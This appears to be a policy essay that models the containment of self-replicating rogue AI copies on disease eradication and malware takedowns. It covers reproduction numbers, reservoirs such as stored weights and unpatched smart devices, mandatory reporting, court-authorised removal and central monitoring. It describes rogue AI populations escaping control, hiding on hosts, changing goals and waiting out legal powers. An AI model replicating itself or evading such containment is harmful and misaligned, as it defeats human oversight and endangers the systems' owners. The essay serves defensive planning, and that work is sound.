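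The table applies these criteria to five diseases and to the different kinds of rogue AI. The entries for AI are judgements, since nobody has yet fought a population of rogue AIs.

| | No other reservoir | Reliable test | Effective intervention | Political will | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eradicated, 1980 |
| Rinderpest (cattle plague) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eradicated, 2011 |
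| Polio | Yes | Partly | Yes, with drawbacks | Missing in places | At least 61 wild cases in 2026 |
| Guinea worm | No | Only at a late stage | Yes | Yes | 10 human cases in 2025 |
| Malaria | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Uneven | Over 26 million infections in one country in 2025 |
| Weight replicator on GPU servers | No | Partly | Partly | Untested | None known |
| Weight replicator on household devices | No | Poor | Weak | Untested | None known |
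| API-dependent replicator | Only if no open model is good enough | Good, for the provider | Strong, until it switches models | Untested, but needs few companies | None known |
| Closed model that installs an open one | No | Partly | Partly | Untested | None known |

A second host species does not always prevent eradication. Rinderpest also infected buffalo and other wild animals, but it died out among them after vaccination had cleared it from cattle. Guinea worm, a parasite people catch by drinking water that contains its larvae, has been harder to eradicate. It also infects dogs and other animals. In 2025 there were 683 known infections in animals, 445 of them in Cameroon, and 10 in people, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). Countries have to stop infections in both people and animals before the WHO can declare the disease eradicated.

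Dowdle argues that a reservoir is not an absolute barrier to eradication if an effective intervention can reach it. Chad's experience with Guinea worm partly supports this. Keeping infected dogs away from water helped the country reduce infections in domestic animals by 47% in 2025, the sixth yearly fall in a row. But in November 2026, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported that animal infections were rising again in one province after several years of decline.

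The last Guinea worm infections are laborious to find because there is no early test. El Nuevo Día's *El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano* (2026) reports that the campaign's next step is to develop tests that work long before symptoms appear, especially for animals. Without such a test, health workers investigated more than a million rumours in 2025, or over 1,400 for each infection they found. Polio infections are hard to count because only about one in 200 causes paralysis, so 61 known cases imply some 12,000 infections. Defenders would likewise miss rogue AI copies that do nothing noticeable, and would count only a small and unrepresentative part of the population.

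An effective intervention need not be a vaccine or a drug. Guinea worm has neither, yet annual cases have fallen from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986. CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate* describes how volunteers taught villagers to filter water through cloth and report cases, often for rewards of $100 or more. Malaria has many more treatments, but efforts against it have been much less successful. Mosquitoes have evolved resistance to insecticides, and the parasite to drugs. Sri Lanka got down to 17 cases in 1963, then cut back its spraying and had more than half a million cases in 1968 and 1969. *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the disease killed 29,938 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2025.

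Polio can rebound when political will fails. Types 2 and 3 of the wild virus have been eradicated, and type 1 remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had two cases in 2022 and six in 2023. In September 2024 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan*. Afghanistan then had 21 cases in 2025 and 50 in 2026 by early November. Pakistan had 11 by 1 December. Afghan officials blame refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), while *Polio* (Herriman, 2026) reports that the virus in three Pakistani cases was genetically linked to Afghanistan. Both can be right, since each country can reinfect the other.

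Political will also includes funding. According to allAfrica, a few donors provided nearly 80% of international aid for fighting neglected tropical diseases between 2018 and 2024, which left the programmes vulnerable when donors cut back.

API-dependent replicators come closest to meeting the criteria. In February 2026, Creative Collaboration's *The rise of Moltbook* noted that OpenClaw ran mainly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the two companies could in effect switch its agents off. They keep that ability only while open models are too weak to replace theirs. Political will might also be easier to find among a few companies than among all governments, some of which may leave the work to others.

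### Where copies could return from

Stored copies of a rogue AI are the reservoir most like virus samples in a laboratory freezer. To be restarted easily, a stored package would need to contain the instructions and agent program as well as the weights. Suppose 10,000 such packages exist in backups and private collections, and each year somebody starts 1% of them, by accident or on purpose. There would then be an average of 100 releases a year, or one a year if investigators destroyed 99% of the packages. If R is 1.5 and every copy has equal prospects, a single release has a 58% chance of starting a lasting population. If R is below 1, even 100 releases all die out unless the copies change. Searching for stored files is therefore a poor substitute for keeping R below 1.

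Open-weight models are a reservoir that defenders can't sensibly try to eliminate. Most people who hold the files use them legitimately, and removing a model from one website doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. An ordinary Qwen file becomes a replicator only when somebody combines it with an agent program and instructions. Until then, it resembles the published genome of a virus, except that a new and more capable version appears every few months. The success rate of released copies can therefore rise over time even if nobody improves the replicator itself.

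A rogue AI population could survive on unpatched devices after owners had cleaned everything else. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) notes that some makers of insecure devices have gone out of business, so those devices will never be patched. If owners replaced 20% of two million such devices each year, and shops sold no more of them, about 215,000 would still be in use after ten years. Replacing them may not help, because new security cameras and video-conferencing kits have chips designed to run small AI models, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. Those chips would make them better hosts than the TV boxes.

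States and criminal groups could also shelter copies. In Alvin Ånestrand's scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, which branches off from the separate forecast *AI 2027*, some governments use rogue AIs for cyberwarfare and others welcome their labour. A cloud provider that discovers a valuable model running on its machines sells the weights instead of reporting it, because it expects the authorities to confiscate the model without compensation. Sheltered copies are more dangerous than a stored file because they can keep learning and can send out new copies whenever defences weaken.

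### If R stays above 1

A population that the response can't push below the threshold eventually fills enough hosts to slow its own growth. In the reinfection model, growth stops when new copies exactly balance losses, b(1 − I) = d. Since b/d is R measured while nearly all hosts are still free, the infected share settles at

I = 1 − d/b = 1 − 1/R

With a million suitable hosts and an average survival of ten days, this gives:

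| R when nearly all hosts are free | Share infected | Copies running | Copies removed and replaced each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 48,000 | 4,800 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 167,000 | 16,700 |
| 2 | 50% | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 75% | 750,000 | 75,000 |

This is the endemic equilibrium, and it is very unsatisfactory for defenders. At an R of 1.2, they clean 16,700 machines a day indefinitely (last column), yet the population stays the same size. An extra sweep gives only brief relief. If it removed 90% of the copies at an R of 2, the population would return to 90% of its former size in about 44 days.

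The number of copies is also a misleading guide to progress. Halving R from 4 to 2 reduces the infected share only from 75% to 50%. Cutting R from 2 to 1.2 brings the share down to 17%, and a further cut of just over a sixth would end the outbreak. A government that judged the response by the number of infected machines might give up after the first stage, when it had already achieved much of the reduction in R needed to end the outbreak.

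Permanence in this model depends on the number of hosts as well as on R. A small population can die out by chance, but the average time this takes rises extremely fast with population size. At an R of 1.2 and the same ten-day survival, a population with 100 suitable hosts would die out after about 14 months on average. With 1,000 hosts, it would take hundreds of thousands of years. Reducing the number of suitable hosts can therefore cause an otherwise permanent population to die out. In practice, it would probably also lower R, because copies would find fewer targets.

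### If R stays below 1 but releases continue

Repeated introductions are the other way copies can be present every year. At an R of 0.8, each release starts a chain of five copies on average, by the formula 1/(1 − R), so 100 releases a year produce about 500 copies. If each copy runs for ten days, about 14 are running on a typical day. The yearly total would be 200 at an R of 0.5 and 1,000 at an R of 0.9.

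This counts as containment because every chain ends, so the population cannot sustain itself. If the releases stopped, the copies would be gone within months at most, whereas at an endemic equilibrium the population would stay the same size. The yearly total in the contained case depends on the number of releases and hardly at all on the number of vulnerable hosts, so a million additional TV boxes would matter only if they raised R.

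Tracers can tell the two situations apart by finding out where copies came from. If each release leads to 1/(1 − R) copies including the first, then the share of copies that came directly from a release is 1 − R. In the example, 100 of the 500 copies came directly from a release, which is 20%, so R is 0.8. If tracers can't find a copy's parent, they may mistake the copy for a new release, which is dangerous because it makes R appear lower than it is.

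A country can keep its measles elimination status despite imported cases and small outbreaks, but it may lose that status if one chain of transmission lasts 12 months or more, as Libnanews' *Rougeole* explains. The United States lost its status in November 2026 because a chain had lasted that long, not because of its more than 6,000 cases that year.

A similar rule for AI would have to count generations instead of months, because software can replicate much faster than measles spreads. A measles generation takes about two weeks, so 12 months is about 26 generations. A replicator with a 50-minute generation would reach 26 generations in under a day, and one with a 40-hour generation would take about six weeks. At an R of 0.8, at most 0.3% of chains would last 26 generations (0.8²⁶). With 100 releases a year, defenders should see such a chain less than once every three years, so two in one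 year would be good evidence that R was higher than 0.8.

Containment can also lapse. Of the 59 countries that had large or disruptive measles outbreaks in 2025, 11 had previously been free of the disease, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). If a replicator has an R0 of 3, defenders who stop 73% of new copies hold R at 0.8. If they stop only 63%, R rises to 1.1, and the next release may start a population that lasts.

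### Conficker, Mirai and Emotet

None of the big malware outbreaks of the last 20 years has been eradicated as smallpox was. The Conficker worm began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw it exploited. In January 2009, estimates of the number of infected machines ranged from 9 to 15 million. Infected machines checked a changing list of domain names for instructions, so a group of companies and researchers registered the names first. The worm's makers lost control of it and abandoned it.

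Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in 2015 that the Conficker worm was still on nearly a million machines after six years. National clean-up centres had made no visible difference, and the number of infected machines was falling more slowly than the number of computers running Windows XP. Estimates for 2019 were around half a million. The counting methods differ, so any trend is rough, but if the number halved every four years from that level, it would take about 75 years to get down to the last machine.

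The outcome for the Conficker worm was closer to elimination of a disease than elimination of an infection, since copies remained but did little harm. The worm persisted without any intelligence and with nobody trying to keep it running. Most of the machines still infected probably belonged to people who had no reason to check for it.

The Mirai malware family outlived the loss of individual botnets. The original botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices in late 2016. In December 2017, a variant called Satori was active at about 280,000 internet addresses within 12 hours, even though police had already caught Mirai's creators. Security researchers have linked the more recent Kimwolf botnet to Aisuru, which was built on Mirai's code. Kimwolf peaked at more than two million devices, making it larger than the original Mirai botnet.

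Emotet is the best evidence that removing every copy may not be enough. US authorities counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Police seized the servers and sent the infected machines an update that deleted Emotet on 25 April 2021. That November, its operators used another criminal group's botnet to install it on new machines, and by March 2022 it was on about 130,000. The reservoir was a group of people who still had the code and a reason to use it. The takedown still stopped Emotet for most of a year and probably did lasting damage, since Emotet was much smaller after its return and has been largely inactive since 2023.

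### Planning for copies that are "here to stay"

In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers advised hardening systems against replicators while preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", as quoted in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. They expect agents to run on all types of hardware, some outside human control, but acknowledge that no full rogue replicator exists yet. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines AI agents finding "ecological niches" on the internet and living off its infrastructure.

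The threat of replication is very likely permanent, because open weights and people willing to misuse them aren't going away. But a population of copies need not be permanent. With R below 1, copies would appear only in short chains of replication that defenders keep ending. Defenders would have to keep their measures in place permanently, as with measles.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work, and that people using AI for their own attacks were currently the bigger danger. Such attacks would make repeated introductions more likely, because criminals could release replicators every week, while a rogue AI might escape once in several years.

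The case for acting early is that a clean-up team of fixed size falls behind as the number of copies grows. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a replicator on household devices would have a doubling time of days. If it doubled every four days, a month's delay would multiply the number of copies by about 180. Early action also gives copies less time to pass on what they have learned, and if copies depend on cooperation, it may push their number below the minimum they need to sustain themselves.

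In Ånestrand's scenario, governments miss that opportunity. In November 2026, 70% of rogue copies exist to earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. Governments concentrate on the destructive copies but never eliminate them, because other copies keep changing their goals. If just 1% of the non-destructive copies among the scenario's 100,000 turned destructive each month, governments would face 970 new ones a month, however efficiently they removed the existing ones. The scenario's rogue population reaches 1.7 million by mid-2027.

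The scenario's dates have proved too early, but its reasoning about goals still seems sound if a population of self-replicating rogue AIs ever forms. Targeting the most harmful copies controls harm only if the remaining copies don't change.

Dowdle warns that eradication campaigns draw resources from other health problems, are easily interrupted by war, and damage credibility and workers' confidence if they fail. A government that declared rogue AI eradicated after one successful sweep would probably have to retract the claim after the next release. Calling the goal elimination avoids this problem because the word implies that the work continues.

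Slow replicators on household devices are the hardest to eliminate, since owners don't look for them and often can't patch the devices. Defenders may have to settle for controlling them, as they did with Conficker. But Conficker became almost harmless because defenders captured the internet addresses it checked for orders, so its makers could no longer send any. That would not disarm an AI copy that chooses its own actions, and internet providers would have to keep blocking its attacks for as long as the devices stayed in use.

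## How much central authority containment needs

An internet provider that blocks attacks from its customers' TV boxes pays for the work, but most of the benefit goes to the people those boxes would have attacked. Patching has the same problem. At an R of 0.8, each infection leads to an average of five, counting itself. If each one costs its victim $1,000, preventing the first saves $5,000 in total, but only $1,000 of that goes to the owner who prevents it. That owner would turn down a $2,000 precaution, even though it would save far more than it costs overall. At an R of 0.9, the owner bears only a tenth of the total cost, so private incentives are weakest when the outbreak is closest to growing.

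Owners can still do much of the work without anyone's permission. Other measures require access to machines that belong to somebody else:

| Measure | What an owner can do alone | What wider authority would add |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and spending limits | Protect its own machines and accounts | Rules for owners who don't bother |
| Monitoring | Watch its own network | A view of signs that look harmless to each company |
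| Tracing | Follow a copy through its own logs | Logs held by other companies |
| Isolating or culling a ring | Act on its own hosts | Action on neighbouring hosts |
| Closing rogue accounts | Refuse a customer | A way to stop the customer moving to the next provider |
| Cleaning abandoned devices | Nothing, since the owner isn't looking | Permission to remove the copy |

### The weakest link

A country that has not eliminated a disease can reinfect every other country. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *Eradication versus control* that the success of eradication therefore depends on the place where conditions for it are worst. He suggested that for polio this might be the Nigerian state of Kano. Kano suspended vaccination in 2003 over rumours about the vaccine, and within a few years the virus had spread from northern Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

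How far this applies to AI copies depends on how they choose targets. Suppose R0 is 4 and there are ten equal countries. Nine have made 90% of their hosts immune, and the tenth only 50%. A disease that mostly stays within borders would have an R of 2 in the tenth country and persist there. Copies that pick hosts at random from the whole world would face an average immunity of 86%, so their R would be 0.56 and they would die out. But copies that notice where their attacks succeed would concentrate on the tenth country, and their R would be close to 2 until they ran short of hosts.

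Whether a country eliminates a disease depends on what it gains. Suppose each of the ten countries would have to spend $200 million once to eliminate a disease. Each can stop its control measures and save money every year from then on only if all ten succeed, because otherwise the disease comes back. At the 3% discount rate Barrett uses, a dollar a year forever is worth about $33 today.

| Country's yearly saving after eradication | Net gain from finishing if another country fails | Net gain from finishing if the other nine finish |
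|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −$200 million | +$133 million |
| $4 million | −$200 million | −$67 million |

A country that would save $10 million a year has reason to finish only if it trusts the others to finish too. In this coordination game, either all the countries finish or none does, and both outcomes are stable. Reliable inspections might be enough to get them all to finish. A country that would save only $4 million a year does better by waiting, even if all the others have finished. If the other nine would each save $10 million a year, they could cover its $67 million loss from finishing by paying less than $8 million each. Without such a payment, somebody would have to force it to finish, and Barrett notes that the WHO has no power to punish governments.

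Smallpox was an easy case. Barrett estimates that eradication was worth about $5 billion to the United States alone, 50 times the roughly $100 million that all foreign donors spent on the campaign. The campaign still struggled to raise money, partly because each donor hoped that others would pay. India also stood to gain far more than it spent, but it had failed to eliminate smallpox by itself because it lacked technical and managerial skills. Money and training can strengthen a weak link like this without anyone having authority over it.

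Barrett (2003) had concluded more pessimistically that eradication generally requires strong international institutions. That conclusion probably fits rogue AI better. For replicators built on public models, governments could never stop guarding against new releases, so a country that eliminated the replicators would save much less. If $7 million of the $10 million came from ending control measures, elimination would cost a country $100 million more than it gained, even if every other country eliminated them too. Governments would then settle for control, where Barrett expects free riding, because as one country does more, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to act.

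### The duty to report disease

Governments have accepted a limited duty to warn one another about outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 and in force since 2007, a government must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours. If the event might become an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within another 24 hours. An event meets that test if at least two of these are true: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them.

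Reports have often come late, for different reasons. The first known SARS patient fell ill in China in November 2002, and China informed the WHO in February 2003. The regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Ebola began spreading in Guinea in about December 2013, but the government did not report it until March 2014 because nobody had recognised the disease. The WHO learned of the COVID-19 cluster in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019, and China replied to its questions on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before its genome became public on 11 January. The revised regulations may have sped up the first notice, but they did not get the most useful information released promptly.

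Governments also have reason to fear the consequences of reporting an outbreak. South Africa announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

Even perfect compliance with the two deadlines would be too slow for the fastest replicators. The deadlines add up to 72 hours, long enough for 86 generations of 50 minutes each. But a population on household devices that doubled every four days would grow by only about 70% in that time.

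### Paying owners to report

Animal health officials have long dealt with farmers' fear of reporting disease by paying for the animals they slaughter, as Britain did during the foot-and-mouth cull. For bird flu, Britain pays for healthy birds that officials cull but not for birds that have already died, so a farmer who delays reporting loses compensation as more birds die. Compensation can also make owners careless, so the United States now requires poultry farms that have had bird flu to pass a check of their precautions before receiving further payments.

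A company that finds a rogue copy faces a similar choice. Suppose that reporting it would lead responders to wipe 200 of the company's machines, at a cost of $500 each, or $100,000 in total. If the company hides the copy, it has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $200,000, an expected cost of $40,000. Hiding costs it less unless compensation covers at least 60% of its losses from reporting. Compensating owners at that rate for all 60,000 machines wiped in the earlier 85% example would take $18 million. That seems cheap, because hidden infections could easily make the whole response fail.

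A larger fine could in theory have the same effect, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to destroy their logs, which tracers need.

### Removing malware with a court's permission

American courts have allowed the FBI to remove malware from private machines without asking their owners first. A 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure made this practical by letting a single judge issue a warrant for damaged computers in five or more court districts.

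In April 2021 the FBI removed web shells, small programs that let an intruder send commands, from hundreds of servers running Microsoft Exchange email software. It did not patch the servers or look for other malware. In January 2024 officials announced that the FBI had removed a botnet used by Chinese state hackers from hundreds of home and office routers. The FBI also blocked the routers from rejoining the botnet, but restarting a router undid the block, and many of the models were too old to receive patches.

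The removal of PlugX, another tool of Chinese state hackers, is the best documented of these operations. According to the Justice Department, the FBI first checked that the deletion commands did not affect legitimate functions. It then used nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, and notified their owners through internet providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* describes a parallel clean-up in ten countries that targeted 5,539 internet addresses.

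The process was slow. Courthouse News reports that the French company Sekoia found the server controlling the infected machines in September 2023, eleven months before the first American warrant. The Record adds that officials were able to delay public disclosure until January, after the deletions were over. Such secrecy may stop hackers from interfering, but it also means the public can't object until the operation is over.

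Even with a court's permission, the FBI needs a technical way to remove a program from other people's machines. In the Exchange and PlugX operations, it removed the malware by sending commands that the malware was built to carry out. A rogue AI copy might have no such command, and a copy with administrator control could lock the FBI out. An American warrant also doesn't authorize the FBI to act on machines abroad.

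### Industry groups and the US–China incident channel

Companies can cooperate without legal power, as they did when they registered the Conficker worm's domain names before its makers could. Several leading AI developers share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Such groups can respond within hours because their members need no warrant to act on their own systems. But the groups can't compel anyone else to act, and a replicator built on an open-weight model could spread entirely on the systems of companies that never joined.

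The nearest intergovernmental counterpart to the health regulations is an agreement between the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

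There has been little public follow-up. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next talks on AI.

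Whether the channel could help against a replicator will depend largely on which incidents trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. If a population doubled every 12 hours and caused serious harm only when it reached 1,000 copies, a warning at the first break-in would come about five days earlier. Reporting break-ins would also produce far more reports. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

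A trusted channel could also help governments work out who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A Chinese denial would be more useful if it came with logs that American experts could check.

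### The dispute over central monitoring

Some of these gaps would close if one authority could see who was using large amounts of computing power and for what. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources and consider making incident reports mandatory. The best argument for central tracking is that copies can move between providers that can't see one another's records. If half of all new copies started at a different provider from their parent, and tracers couldn't follow them there, tracers would locate about 43% of copies instead of 85%. R in the ring example would then rise from 0.83 to 1.9.

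The objections to central authority are also serious. An authority that inspects workloads could learn what companies are developing and what journalists or political groups are working on. Most of the people it investigated would have nothing to do with rogue AI, since most alarms in a broad search would be false.

Officials could also misuse the system. A US court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign intelligence database, including searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A government that could switch off computing power anywhere could use that ability against its opponents or foreign competitors.

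A central system would also be a single point of failure. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A register of the world's large GPU clusters would similarly attract a rogue AI looking for hosts. Mistakes in a central system would spread widely. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

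A worldwide authority is politically unlikely for now. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Tracing doesn't require such an authority either. Tracers need to link records of the same payer, credentials or instruction text across companies, and they can do that without a government reading everyone's workloads.

### Narrower powers

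Mandatory reporting is the least intrusive option. Its value depends heavily on the deadline:

| Time allowed for a report | Growth if copies double every 12 hours | Growth if copies double every four days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 72 hours | 64-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 15 days | Copies run out of hosts | 13-fold |

The European Union's main cybersecurity directive requires companies to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. Both deadlines count from when somebody notices the incident, and Anthropic took seven months to notice its January incident.

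A duty to look for rogue copies could fall on cloud companies, which already hold the records. Suppose that copies have an R0 of 3 and start 0.3 others a day, as in the earlier example, and that companies with monitoring remove the copies they detect after one day. If the five companies that own 71% of AI computing power detected 95% of the copies on their machines, R would fall to about 1.2. Companies with about 78% of the hosts would have to take part to bring R below 1. This estimate assumes that copies don't avoid the companies that monitor, so the share needed is probably higher.

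Independent auditors could test a company's monitoring by placing harmless imitation copies on its machines and counting how many the company finds. They could also measure false alarms, which matter more to ordinary customers. To trace copies that move between them, providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding entries that appear on two lists without revealing the rest. It would show which payment cards or instruction files two providers had in common. It would miss copies that used a new card and reworded their instructions each time.

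Responders would still sometimes need to act on other people's machines within minutes. A law could let them isolate a ring at once and require a judge to review the decision within, say, three days. If the review had to come first, a population that doubled every 12 hours could grow 64-fold in those three days. This power should cover isolation, which a judge can reverse, but not culling.

Giving powers an expiry date limits abuse because officials have to justify each renewal, as the FBI did with its series of warrants against PlugX. But the powers, with renewals, must last until the copies are gone. At an R of 0.8 and an average survival of ten days, a population shrinks by about 2% a day, so 1,000 copies would take almost a year to fall to one. A single 90-day power would end with about 165 still running, and growth would resume if R then rose above 1. Three 90-day renewals would cover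 the whole decline. Copies able to plan might also wait for a known expiry date, so a month with little activity would be a poor reason to refuse a renewal.
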